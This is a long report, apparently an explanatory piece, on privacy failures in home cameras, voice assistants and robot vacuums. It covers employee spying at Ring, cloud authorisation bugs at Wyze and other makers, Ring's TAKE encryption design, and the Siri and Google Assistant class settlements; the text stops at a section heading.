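Until September 2017, every Ring employee could open any customer's video without that person's password. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch footage from bedrooms. The FTC alleged that Ring stored the videos unencrypted and that, until July 2017, nothing prevented staff from downloading and keeping them.

From June to August 2017, one employee used this access to watch thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom," "Master Bathroom" and "Spy Cam." According to the complaint, he did this hundreds of times, often for an hour or more a day.

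A female colleague, not Ring's systems, noticed what the employee was doing. She told her supervisor, who at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to look at so many accounts. The supervisor took the report further only after noticing that all the videos were of "pretty girls". Ring then examined part of the employee's activity and dismissed him.

The supervisor's first reply shows how hard it is for colleagues to recognize misconduct when an engineer's job can involve opening thousands of strangers' videos, because the misconduct looks much like ordinary work. Limiting each worker to the videos needed for a particular task would have prevented most of the viewing and made the rest easier to notice.

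Ring restricted access to customers' videos in stages, and the FTC described further abuses during that period. After September 2017, customer service agents needed the customer's consent to open a video, but hundreds of other workers did not. In January 2018, an employee found a colleague's camera by searching for her email address and watched her stored recordings. In February 2018, while improving its security to appeal to potential buyers of the company, Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. Amazon bought Ring that month. Around the same time, a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos. Most employees did not need the customer's consent to watch a private video until February 2019.

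Consent rules do not cover every kind of leak. In May 2018 a Ring employee gave a customer's former husband information about her recordings. In August 2020 a whistleblower told Ring that a former employee had given Ring devices to a number of people, watched their videos without their knowledge between March 2018 and September 2019, and taken copies when he left.

Ring learned of these incidents because somebody happened to report them, and the FTC concluded that the company had "no idea" how many others there were. Some record of viewing must have existed, because Ring was able to review the employee's activity and there is a figure for the number of women he watched. But apparently neither software nor staff routinely checked that record for patterns such as one worker repeatedly viewing the same bedroom. The complaint gives two dates for when such monitoring began, January 2018 in one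 place and February 2019 in another. In either case, the known incidents are a minimum. The FTC thought it highly likely that there were many more, which is plausible but impossible to confirm because Ring had relied on reports to find them.

Telesforo Aviles, a technician for the US home-security company ADT, installed and serviced systems around Dallas. He gave himself access to customers' cameras by adding his own email address to their accounts for ADT Pulse, an app that controls the alarm and shows the cameras. He told some customers that he needed to do this temporarily for testing, and didn't tell others at all. According to the US Department of Justice, he noted which homes had attractive women in them, and over about four and a half years he opened roughly 200 accounts more than 9,600 times. Aviles pleaded guilty in January 2021 and was later sentenced to 52 months in prison, so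 these facts are better established than the allegations against Ring.

Aviles's access looked the same in ADT's system as that of a relative whom the owner had invited. Tighter rules on employees' tools would not have stopped him, because he was not using those tools. If ADT had messaged owners whenever somebody joined their account, any owner who read the message would have discovered him. ADT could also have noticed that one email address was attached to about 200 unrelated households.

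### Faults in the company's cloud

When a customer opens a camera's app, the company's server should check who the person is (authentication) and whether they may see that camera (authorisation). A stolen password defeats the first check. In several incidents since 2021, the second check was missing or faulty, and some customers saw strangers' homes without trying to.

On February 16, 2024, an outage at Amazon's cloud business took cameras made by Wyze, a US company, offline for several hours. Wyze told customers in its *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) that when the cameras came back online all at once, about 13,000 users received thumbnails from other people's cameras in their apps. Of these users, 1,504 tapped on a thumbnail. Most taps only enlarged the image, but some could have opened a video.

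Wyze traced the fault to another company's caching software, which it had recently added to store frequently used information so that the system did not have to look it up each time. Under the sudden load, the software mixed up which device belonged to which user, and Wyze had been relying on that stored information to decide what each user could see. Wyze then added another check before showing anyone a video and stopped using cached information to match users with devices.

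These figures and this explanation are Wyze's own, though they are a fairly frank admission. In the notice, Wyze also pointed out that it had a security team and a reward scheme for researchers, and was undergoing outside audits when the incident happened. None of these measures caught the fault, which appeared only when a very large number of cameras reconnected at once.

Eufy, a camera brand of the Chinese company Anker, had a similar failure in May 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported that a software bug during a server upgrade gave some customers access to strangers' live feeds, saved videos, contact details and settings for a little under two hours. The bug affected 0.001% of users, in countries including the United States, Australia and Brazil. One customer with three small children wrote on Reddit that they were "very worried" others were looking at the family's cameras.

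Similar faults have appeared in robot vacuum cleaners, many of which now carry cameras and map the rooms they clean. In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and made floor plans of their owners' homes.

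Azdoufal reported the fault to the technology site The Verge, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Lichtenberg argues that AI coding tools will let people with less technical knowledge find such flaws. That may be true, but Azdoufal's case is not a good test of it because he writes software for a living.

Encryption between the vacuum and the server did not protect the data, because the server would send it to the wrong person. DroneXL (2026), a site that covers drones, compared the fault to one at DJI in 2017, when permissions also failed even though the encryption worked.

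A few months later, a researcher known as tokay0 published a more serious flaw in vacuums made by the US company SharkNinja. Each Shark vacuum carries a certificate, a file that identifies it to the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explained that SharkNinja had never restricted a certificate to the machine it came from. Anyone who copied one could take full control of other vacuums served from the same region of Amazon's cloud. They could then open the live camera feed or retrieve the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

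Tokay0 tried this only on vacuums he had bought himself. He also watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those machines, 673,816 responded to a test command, but there is no evidence that anyone spied through them. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Rogerson (2026) quoted Edwin Shuttleworth, a professional security tester, who called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

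DJI fixed its fault within weeks and later paid Azdoufal $30,000. Tokay0 said he first wrote to SharkNinja on March 1, 2026, and that the company played down the problem and missed a promised July deadline. SharkNinja patched the flaw on July 20, after he had published his method, and then said it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix required changing only the permissions in SharkNinja's cloud account, so owners could not have made it themselves.

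Sometimes one supplier's weakness affects several brands. The Verge reported that up to 1.1 million baby monitors and cameras made by the Chinese company Meari Technology could expose video feeds, stored photos, email addresses and locations. Parents had bought them under names such as Arenti, Boifun and ieGeek. Meari told The Verge that it had resolved the biggest problem, but owners still needed to install new software, and it was unclear whether every device could run it. Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors* includes the company's statement that it mainly supplied US clients with hardware alone or with products that do not connect to a network. Consumer Reports could not check this because Meari had not provided a list of the affected products sold in the US before publication, despite repeated requests. Consumer Reports policy fellow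 Stacey Higginbotham said that "good cybersecurity is invisible to consumers", who can't tell which products are risky.

End-to-end encryption would have reduced the harm from some of these faults. A Wyze customer who received a stranger's clip could not have viewed it without the stranger's key. Encryption would have helped less against the Shark flaw, which gave an attacker control of the vacuum that was filming. Preventing that attack required a simple rule in the cloud that limited each certificate to its own vacuum.

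### Images that were supposed to stay private

Eufy sold cameras to buyers who were trying to avoid the cloud. It advertised end-to-end encryption and local storage, which kept recordings on a device in the home. In November 2022 the security consultant Paul Moore found that his Eufy equipment was sending data to the cloud even with cloud storage turned off. It also appeared that anyone with the right address could watch a camera's live stream in VLC, an ordinary video player, according to MacRumors' *Anker Admits Eufy Cameras Did Not Offer End-to-End Encryption as Promised* (2023).

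Eufy said that if an owner chose alerts with a picture, the system had to store the picture briefly in the cloud to send it to the phone, and it admitted that it had not made this clear. The live streams were harder to explain, because anyone with a stream's web address could watch it without logging in. The address worked like a password that the owner had not chosen, did not know about and could not change.

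By the end of January 2023, Anker had admitted that the cameras did not provide the end-to-end encryption it had promised. The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated and in January 2025 announced a $450,000 settlement with three companies that distribute Eufy cameras. Her office found that the video streams were not always securely encrypted, according to the press release reproduced in *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (Dissent, 2025). Its other main finding, as summarised by the law firm Hunton, was that anyone with the address of an active feed could open it without proving who they were. These are a regulator's findings from a settled case, but Moore's tests and Anker's admission are consistent with them.

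Requiring a login for every stream and encrypting it from end to end would have fixed the security flaw, but the false advertising needed a different remedy. Ordinary buyers who chose Eufy for its privacy had no practical way to discover the uploads. Moore found them by examining what his own equipment sent, and an independent tester could do the same before a product goes on sale.

The FTC alleged that before December 2017, Ring told customers only that it could use their recordings to improve its products, and that it put this in the middle of long legal terms. The terms did not explain that employees and contractors might watch the videos, which some did to label people and objects for training software.

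In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images taken by test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum made by the US company iRobot, had ended up in private groups on social media. The investigation was based on 15 images, one of which showed a woman sitting on a toilet. The robots had taken them in 2020 in the homes of employees and paid testers, so that iRobot could teach its software to recognise furniture and other obstacles. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data, and some of Scale AI's workers in Venezuela shared them online.

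None of the Roombas involved had been bought by ordinary customers. iRobot said that the testers had signed agreements, that the robots carried a bright green sticker with a recording notice, and that the workers had broken the rules by sharing the images. It stopped working with Scale AI. But in a second article in January 2023, several testers told the magazine that they felt misled about how iRobot would handle their data and had not expected strangers to look at the images.

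iRobot could have blurred people before sharing the images, since labellers do not need to see faces to mark the edge of a sofa. It could also have required labellers to work on computers that prevented them from copying the pictures. The company told testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's view, but this was difficult because the robot moved from room to room on its own.

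## What companies changed after the incidents

Companies changed their products in five main ways. They asked customers for permission before letting people listen to recordings, offered ways to delete recordings, moved some processing onto the device, made accounts harder to break into and, most recently, gave up some of their ability to access the data they store. These changes vary greatly in how much protection they offer. Consent screens and deletion menus work only if the company and its staff respect them. Encryption, however, can keep out even employees who ignore the rules, provided the company does not hold the keys.

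### Permission to listen

Apple changed its defaults the most. On August 28, 2019, it apologised for the Siri grading program and said it would no longer keep audio of Siri requests unless the customer opted in. Only Apple's own employees would listen to these recordings, and they would try to delete any that Siri had made by accident. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts of requests from customers who had not opted in. It added the opt-in choice to iPhones in a software update that October.

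Google took a similar approach in September 2019. It asked existing customers to confirm whether they wanted it to save their audio, told them that people might listen, and limited review to those who agreed. Amazon kept both storage and review on by default, but in August 2019 it added a setting that let Alexa customers withdraw their recordings from human review.

Whether people must opt in or opt out matters a great deal because most people leave settings alone. After these changes, if a household did nothing, Google sent none of its new clips to reviewers, but Amazon still could, although Alexa users could now find out about the reviewers and refuse.

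| Company | Default after the 2019 changes | More recent default |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Keeps no audio, but keeps transcripts. Reviewers hear volunteers only. | Apple described the same rule for audio in January 2025. |
| Google | Keeps no audio. Reviewers hear volunteers only. | Gemini for Home keeps activity for 18 months, but audio only if the user turns on a separate setting. |
| Amazon | Keeps audio until the customer deletes it. Reviewers may listen unless the customer opts out. | Customers must still choose a shorter period, or choose not to save recordings. |

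Google's current default protects the audio of a request better than its content. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and any background conversations, but it still includes what the person said, such as a question about a medical symptom.

In 2019, Amazon let customers delete recordings by voice and set them to expire automatically. These controls are useful to people who know about them, but they depend on Amazon deleting the recordings, and the FTC later alleged that it had not always done so.

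### Speech that stayed in the speaker

Apple and Amazon enabled some devices to process voice requests without uploading the audio, which kept those recordings from reviewers. In 2021 Apple began recognising Siri requests directly on newer iPhones, so the audio no longer had to go to its servers by default. Amazon offered a similar option on three Echo models to US customers who spoke to Alexa in English. If they chose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", the device turned the request into text, sent the text to the cloud and deleted the audio.

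Amazon withdrew the option not to send voice recordings to its servers on March 28, 2025. It told the customers who had used the option, by email, that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on its cloud's processing power. It switched them to "Don't save recordings", a setting that sends audio to Amazon's servers and deletes it after the request is handled. Amazon said it was concentrating on the privacy controls that customers used most.

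Critics objected that Amazon was removing a protection that people had deliberately chosen, less than two years after it agreed to pay $25 million over its handling of Alexa data. They also pointed out that customers who don't save recordings lose Voice ID, the feature that tells household members apart.

Amazon's reason is only partly convincing. A large language model is too big to run on a kitchen speaker, so requests do have to reach the cloud, but the old option already sent them there as text, which a language model can use. Newer assistants may do better with audio because it includes pauses and emphasis, but Amazon did not make that argument in its email. Low use is also weak evidence that customers did not care, since most Echo models never had the option.

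### A login that owners could not skip

Ring's simplest fix after the break-ins was to require two-step login, starting in February 2020. Few customers had turned it on while it was optional. Owners can receive the login code by text message or through an authenticator app, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*. The account settings also list every phone and computer signed in, so owners can remove any they do not recognise.

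Ring was less strict about data it shared itself. In early 2020, EFF researchers discovered that Ring was passing user data to outside tracking services. Ring responded by adding a way to opt out, according to Consumer Reports, but this does not help owners who never use it.

Two-step login also does not stop people who do not need the customer's login, such as Ring's own staff or a police officer with a warrant.

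### Police requests end and return

By 2019, Ring had partnered with hundreds of police departments and was supplying them with talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Police could use a tool named Request for Assistance to ask Ring owners near a crime for video. They needed no warrant because the owners could refuse.

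When Ring closed the tool in January 2024, EFF welcomed the decision but said it came after "years of cozy relationships with police". The group still wanted Ring to turn on end-to-end encryption for everyone and to stop recording sound by default, because reports had found the microphones picked up conversations from farther away than people assumed.

Ring brought police requests back in 2025 under the name Community Requests. Outside companies such as Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, now handle the video that owners choose to share. Matthew Guariglia of EFF complained that Ring would again be "in the business of making sure you get requests directly from police." Owners can still refuse the requests or hide them altogether. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, warned that owners who share a video lose control over how long the police keep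 it and how they use it.

Ring planned to add a second partner, Flock Safety, whose cameras read car number plates for police. In February 2026, it advertised Search Party, a feature it had introduced the year before, during the Super Bowl. When somebody reports a lost dog in Ring's Neighbors app, Search Party scans footage from participating Ring cameras nearby. During wildfires, it also scans for signs of fire. Ring turned the feature on by default. It asks owners before sharing a matching clip, but not before each scan.

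The advertisement raised fears among critics, including Senator Markey, that software able to find a dog through a network of doorbells could one day find a person. Within days, Ring cancelled the Flock partnership, which had not yet started. Gizmodo attributed the decision to the backlash, while Ring said the work would have taken more time and money than it had expected. The timing supports Gizmodo's explanation, though Ring's may also be true. The change was narrow, because Ring kept Community Requests, Search Party and its work with Axon.

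### Encryption for those who asked for it

Search Party and police requests both depend on video that someone other than the owner can access. EFF (2020) pointed out that before cloud storage, police who wanted private footage had to visit the owner and ask. The owner therefore knew about the request, and the need to visit limited how many requests police could make. Once the video was on a company's servers, police could take a warrant to the company, and its employees could watch without asking anyone. EFF called on Ring to adopt end-to-end encryption, which would prevent both police and employees from viewing footage without the owner's involvement.

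Ring began offering optional end-to-end encryption in 2021. EFF praised the move and asked Ring to make encryption the default. The Mozilla Foundation objected that it did not work on every device and took "a LOT of steps" to turn on. Ring (2022) later extended the option to battery-powered cameras.

The larger obstacle was that owners had to give up features to use encryption. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists about 20 that stopped working, including person detection, shared users, links to clips, round-the-clock recording and watching the doorbell on an Echo Show. Two people could not watch live video on their phones at the same time. Owners who later turned encryption off lost the videos recorded with it.

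Ring has not published how many customers accepted these terms. It has since disabled this version and replaced it with one that owners can set for each camera and that keeps round-the-clock recording. The new version still doesn't support shared users or searches by Ring's software.

Some of this trade-off comes from where Ring processes video. Consumer Reports recommends cameras that support Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, which is encrypted end to end but still tells the owner whether the camera detected a person, a package or an animal. An Apple TV or HomePod in the home analyses the video before it goes to the cloud, so the owner needs one of those devices and an iPhone. Ring analyses video on its own servers, so it cannot offer the features without the encryption keys.

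### How Throw Away the Key Encryption works

On August 26, 2026, Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), a compromise that lets its servers open new video for a day and then destroys their means of opening it. Ring will make TAKE the default worldwide and keep end-to-end encryption as an option. The technical details come from Ring's white paper, *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), published the same day.

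Each camera has a group whose members can work out the keys to its video. The group contains the camera, the owner's phones, tablets and browsers, and anyone the owner shares the camera with. Under TAKE, but not under end-to-end encryption, it also contains a "cloud member", which acts for Ring's servers. Only the owner's authorised apps and browsers can add or remove the cloud member. The groups run on Messaging Layer Security, an open standard for encrypting content shared among many devices.

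The camera uses a secret that the group shares to calculate a key for a 24-hour period, then a key for each hour within it, and then a key for each five minutes. It encrypts the video with the five-minute keys. The owner's phone has the same secret and can calculate the same keys, so the camera does not need to send it a new one every five minutes. Somebody who stole one five-minute key could open five minutes of video from one camera.

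Ring's servers keep their copy of the secrets inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer in Amazon's cloud. Operators cannot log in to it, and it has no permanent storage or general network connection. Another system releases the stored secrets to the enclave only after checking that it is running exactly the software Ring has approved. If an owner uses a feature such as Smart Alerts, which recognises what the camera has seen, the service behind that feature requests the necessary five-minute key from the enclave, decrypts the video, analyses it and erases the key from its memory.

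The enclave deletes each key once it is 24 hours old by replacing the secret behind it, *s*, with *f*(*s*), where *f* is a one-way function, and discarding *s*. It can still calculate later keys from *f*(*s*), but the expired keys are gone because working back to *s* is not feasible. Ring keeps no backups of the database of secrets, since a backup would preserve the old ones.

When Ring's servers need to handle an older video, for example to adjust its quality to a slow connection, the owner's app sends them the key, and they discard it when they finish. The servers cannot request a key themselves. The app chooses the key level that covers the period the owner wants to watch, so it may send more than a single five-minute key. Someone who scrolls through an afternoon's recordings could therefore briefly give Ring a key to the whole day.

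### One clip over a week

Suppose a newer doorbell camera records a courier at 3:02 p.m. on a Monday. The owner uses Smart Alerts, and the owner's sister is a shared user.

| Time | Who can decrypt the clip under TAKE | Who can decrypt it under end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| At capture | The owner's devices, the sister's devices, and Ring's services for features the owner uses | The owner's devices |
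| After 2 hours | The same | The owner's devices |
| After 25 hours | The owner's and sister's devices | The owner's devices |
| After a week | The owner's and sister's devices, and Ring's servers briefly if somebody's app sends them the key | The owner's devices |

When the owner turns on end-to-end encryption, Ring removes shared users, so the sister cannot see the clip. Under TAKE, she can see it only if she accepted her invitation before the camera recorded it, because new members cannot calculate earlier keys.

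Some older Ring doorbells cannot apply TAKE encryption themselves, so Ring's servers apply it as soon as the video arrives. Video from these models therefore has less protection before it reaches the servers. These models also cannot use end-to-end encryption.

Destroying the key also does not delete the information Ring's software has already extracted from the video. One Ring feature writes a description of each event, and a note that a courier came at 3:02 may reveal as much as the clip. The white paper sets a 24-hour limit on the keys to the video but gives none for these descriptions or for the data that makes search possible.

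### An employee who wants to watch

The Ring employee who spied on women in 2017 could open any stored video. TAKE would have blocked his access to nearly all of it. With TAKE, if a camera records about the same amount every day and the owner keeps 60 days of video, Ring's servers can open roughly one-sixtieth of the archive at any time.

Deleting recordings after 24 hours would not have stopped him on its own, because he came back day after day for months and could have watched each new day's recordings. Until recordings are deleted, customers depend on Ring's access controls. Ring had nothing comparable to the enclave in 2017. The enclave gives keys to software services and not to individual employees, limits each service to what its feature needs, and logs every key release, with automatic alarms.

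The enclave protects the secrets, but the service that analyses the video runs outside it and handles both the key and the decrypted pictures. An engineer with enough control over that service might be able to copy them. Ring says it is exploring a way to release keys only to services that run in their own enclaves.

TAKE might also have helped in a case like that of Aviles, the ADT technician who added his own email address to customers' accounts. Ring's system can give an installer a role that expires automatically. It also lists each new device in a log that the owner can read and Ring cannot secretly alter. But an installer who borrows the customer's phone to set up a camera could still invite himself as an ordinary user, and many owners will never read the log.

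### A stolen password

Under the new system, an intruder who signs in to a Ring account also needs the encryption keys on their phone to watch live or stored video. The phone can get the keys through approval from one of the owner's devices, a twelve-word recovery phrase, a passkey, or a backup in the owner's Apple or Google account. An attacker with a list of leaked passwords would therefore need a password that works, the two-step code and the encryption keys.

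TAKE is most vulnerable when the owner first turns it on. Ring then adds every phone and browser signed in to the account, so that customers don't have to enrol each device themselves. If an intruder is already signed in, their device may receive the keys too. This is a realistic risk, because some of the earlier Ring intruders kept their access for weeks. Owners can reduce it by checking the list of signed-in devices before they turn TAKE on.

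Camera-based recovery creates a different risk. TAKE stores a recovery key on compatible cameras by default, so an owner who loses a phone can sign in on a new one, stand near the camera and regain access. Requiring someone to be near the camera works well against a hacker in another country, but less well against a former partner who knows the password, can receive the login code and can walk up to the front door. Owners can turn off camera-based recovery, and it is not available under end-to-end encryption.

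The white paper promises to protect video and its sound, but it does not claim that encryption would stop an intruder from changing settings or talking through the speaker. In the worst of the Ring break-ins, strangers spoke to children. Two-step login remains the main protection against this kind of intrusion.

### A demand from the police

Police who bring Ring a warrant for a week-old clip recorded under TAKE will get a file that neither they nor Ring can open. Ring told Gizmodo that it would still hand over encrypted video files and account details in response to a valid legal demand. To watch the video, police would need the owner's cooperation, or an order aimed at the owner or the owner's phone. This is close to how EFF described requests working before cloud storage, when the owner usually knew about them.

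It is less clear whether Ring can access a video in the first 24 hours. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* state that the company can access only videos that are not protected by TAKE or end-to-end encryption. But according to the white paper, Ring's services can decrypt a TAKE video during the first day. Ring may mean that its software can open the video to provide features to the customer, but its staff cannot extract a copy. A prosecutor could reply that Ring writes the software and decides which version the enclave accepts, and could ask a court to order a change. The guidelines do not address that possibility.

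Timing matters most in emergencies, when Ring may give police video without a warrant. After a kidnapping or death threat, police are likely to request video within hours, while Ring's servers still have the keys. Ring also promises to preserve information for 90 days when police make a lawful request, with one possible 90-day extension. For a TAKE video, that would preserve the locked file, but the enclave does not release a key outside the permitted period, even if somebody delays deleting the key.

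This protection can hinder investigations. The FBI recovered video from Nancy Guthrie's Nest doorbell because readable leftover data was still in the company's systems. Under TAKE, a camera's leftover data would be unreadable after a day unless investigators could find a device that held the keys, such as the missing person's phone, which may also be lost.

TAKE also has no effect on clips that owners choose to share, so police who receive a clip through a Community Request have an ordinary video. It doesn't settle the objection to Search Party either, because Ring can still analyse new footage from a whole neighbourhood.

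### Praise and objections

In *Ring is throwing away its key to your videos*, the technology writer Folgner (2026), a self-described long-time sceptic of Ring, credited the company for giving up its key to users' videos, a step it cannot easily reverse. "Policies get rewritten in an afternoon," he wrote, whereas a destroyed key is gone. That is true for video already recorded, but Ring could still change how it treats future video by updating its software.

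EFF was more critical. In *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) conceded that the system might add a "speed bump" for anyone seeking full video, but argued that it falls well short of the privacy people should demand from a home camera. This is consistent with what EFF has asked for since 2020. EFF also named Ring and five other companies in its "Encrypt It Already" campaign for end-to-end encryption.

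The disagreement is partly about what customers would do if they had to choose. End-to-end encryption protects the people who use it better than TAKE does, but it had been available for five years without becoming the norm. TAKE's weaker protection covers everyone, including owners who never open the settings. It is a real improvement for most Ring customers, because their practical alternative has been a system in which Ring could open their whole archive. It still leaves EFF's objection that Ring could have analysed video inside the home, as Apple does, and offered strong encryption with fewer sacrifices.

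Folgner's most serious objection is that nobody outside Ring has published a check of the system. "Every claim in it is Ring describing Ring," he wrote of the white paper. Messaging Layer Security is open to inspection, but Ring designed the enclave software and the deletion process itself. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, likewise argued that such protection is only as good as the independent evidence for it. The site also saw an advantage in Ring's specific commitments, because a customer who sues can compare the product with them. Eufy's false claims about its cameras, which a consultant exposed by testing his own equipment, are a good reason to want outside tests without waiting for a lawsuit.

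Folgner also pointed out that the encryption keys belong to the owner and that nobody asks the delivery driver or the neighbour walking a dog for permission. Encryption protects bystanders from Ring's staff and from hackers, but they have no say in whether the owner records them, keeps the clip or posts it. In June 2026, a Virginia man who has never owned a Ring camera sued Amazon over its face recognition.

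A newer concern is how long the encryption will last. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies called for faster upgrades after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. *Planning a Post-Quantum Migration for Enterprise Java* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and named no product. It also reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected. TAKE uses an elliptic-curve method for the signatures that identify each device, and Ring was still only exploring stronger key-exchange protection designed to resist quantum computers.

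This does not mean that anyone can open a Ring video today. Ring can update the system, and its underlying standard allows newer methods. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) recommended in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that ordinary users keep their software up to date. But an update cannot protect a copy that has already left Ring's servers, such as an encrypted file in a police archive.

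### How far the rollout has come

Amazon said it would roll out TAKE to customers in phases from September 2026 and make it the default once the rollout was complete. Ring invites customers to enrol when their accounts become eligible, and until then its servers can still open their stored video. Amazon gave no completion date, and PPC Land noted that without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many people the new default covers at any given time.

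Ring said that some recovery methods and features would not work with TAKE until the rollout was complete, even for customers who had already enrolled. Early users with fewer ways to recover their keys have more reason to write down the twelve-word phrase, because Ring cannot restore their access if they lose all the others.

Enrolling does not change the protection on existing recordings. An owner who stores video for 180 days and enrolled on October 1, 2026 will still have some recordings under the old system until the end of March 2027.

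## What class settlements and regulators' orders required

Apple, Google and Ring made most of their early changes without a court order and could therefore reverse them. Amazon reversed such a change in 2025, when it withdrew the Echo setting that kept recordings out of the cloud. Customers who wanted compensation and regulators who wanted lasting changes had to go to court.

### Two routes from an incident to a payment

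A person whose speaker recorded a conversation by mistake has little reason to sue alone, because a lawyer would cost far more than the case could bring in. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must first certify the class by deciding that its members' claims are similar enough to try together. If the two sides settle, an administrator notifies the members, who can claim a share, object or opt out. The judge then holds a hearing and decides whether the deal is fair. Lawyers' fees and costs come out of the settlement fund before claimants receive anything.

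A class settlement ends the dispute for the company. Class members who do not opt out lose the right to sue over the same events, even if they never file a claim.

The FTC's process is shorter than a class action. The agency investigates, writes a complaint, negotiates a consent order with the company and asks a court to approve it. Once a judge signs the order, it has the force of law. The FTC does not have to find customers who lost money, and the order can govern the company's conduct for years.

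The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the law against unfair and deceptive practices, but it can seek civil penalties under the children's privacy rule. Ring's payment went to customers as refunds, while Amazon's payment over children's Alexa recordings was a penalty that went to the government.

### Siri: about $8 a device

The Siri lawsuit followed a 2019 Guardian report that contractors were listening to recordings. Customers accused Apple of recording private conversations without consent when Siri was activated by mistake. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million but admitted no wrongdoing, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

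Tens of millions of people in the United States could claim under Apple's Siri settlement because it covered iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple Watches, HomePods, Apple TVs and iPod touches owned between September 17, 2014 and the end of 2024. Claimants had to state under oath that Siri had activated by accident on their device, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. They could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices. Apple customers received emails and postcards about the settlement, according to Fortune (2025), but could also claim without receiving a notice.

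Claimants' oaths about accidental activations were hard to check. Few people keep a note of an accidental activation, and Apple's practice had been to remove the identifier from a recording after six months.

Claims in Apple's $95 million Siri settlement closed on July 2, 2025, and payments began arriving on January 23, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*. Claimants received about $8.02 per device, or $40.10 for the maximum of five. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports 2.4 million claims and about $35 million in legal and administrative costs.

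After costs, about $60 million remained, enough to pay $8.02 for each of 7.5 million devices. If the administrator accepted all 2.4 million claims, the average claim covered about three devices and paid about $25. Claimants could have received the full $20 a device only if they had claimed for three million devices or fewer.

The administrator had expected 3% to 5% of eligible people to claim. If the 2.4 million claims fell within that range, 48 million to 80 million people were eligible, and Apple paid $1 to $2 per eligible person.

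The agreement also required Apple to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings made before October 2019, and to explain on a web page how customers can opt in to sharing their audio. Apple had introduced that opt-in choice more than five years earlier, so the deletion requirement was more useful than the web page.

### Google Assistant: seven years, and no promise to change

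The first plaintiffs sued Google on July 25, 2019, the same month that VRT published its investigation. They argued that Google had intercepted conversations in violation of federal and California wiretap laws, unlawfully disclosed stored communications to outside reviewers, and broken the promises in its privacy policy.

The plaintiffs also accused Google of using the recordings to target advertising (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). They alleged that some devices could start recording at sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026). Google denied wrongdoing throughout.

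The case survived three rounds of motions to dismiss. But in December 2022, Judge Beth Labson Freeman certified only a class of people who had bought Google's own devices, and only for claims of breach of contract and unfair competition. She declined to certify two other classes, people whom the Assistant had recorded by mistake and people whose recordings had reached human reviewers, so those with the most obvious privacy complaint could not sue as a group.

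The class of buyers had about 30 million members, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Google asked the judge to throw out their claims in February 2025, arguing that the buyers could not prove most of what the law required. The two sides settled before she ruled.

In the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google agreed to pay $68 million to two groups. The first consists of people who bought a Google speaker, smart display or Pixel phone. The second, which the judge had earlier refused to treat as a class, includes people whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake or passed to an outside reviewer. This second group covers users and members of their households, but not visitors.

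The administrator divides the money by points. According to the settlement-tracking site Open Class Actions, a buyer gets four points for each device, up to three devices, and a person in the privacy group gets one point. Someone in both groups can add the points together. The purchases and recordings must fall between May 18, 2016 and March 19, 2026.

About 1.49 million people filed claims, and Rijo reported that buyers could expect roughly $18 to $56 and members of the privacy group $2 to $10. The buyers' range is consistent with about $4.67 a point, or about $19 for one device and $56 for three. At that rate, a customer who bought two Nest Hubs and was also accidentally recorded would have nine points, worth about $42. The customer's partner, who bought nothing but was heard in the same recording, would get about $5.

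The points reflect the strength of each group's legal position, which is reasonable given that the buyers had a certified class and the others did not. But the division is an odd way to compensate people for lost privacy. The customer and the partner in this example lost the privacy of the same conversation, yet the customer has nine points to the partner's one and so receives nine times as much.

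Freeman gave the settlement final approval on October 13, 2026 and overruled seven objections. She awarded the lawyers about $22.7 million in fees, a third of the fund, plus $1 million in costs, and halved the payments to the four named plaintiffs to $5,000 each. That leaves at most about $44 million for claimants, an average of just under $30 each. When Rijo wrote on October 19, she had not yet entered the formal judgment required before any money can be paid. An appeal could delay payments by another one to three years, according to Open Class Actions.

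The agreement requires Google only to pay money, not to change its practices. It states that "Defendants do not agree to provide any injunctive or prospective relief." Google had already stopped sending reviewers new audio from customers who had not agreed. The settlement does not prevent it from starting again, although Google's published promises and the privacy laws still apply.

### The FTC's order against Ring

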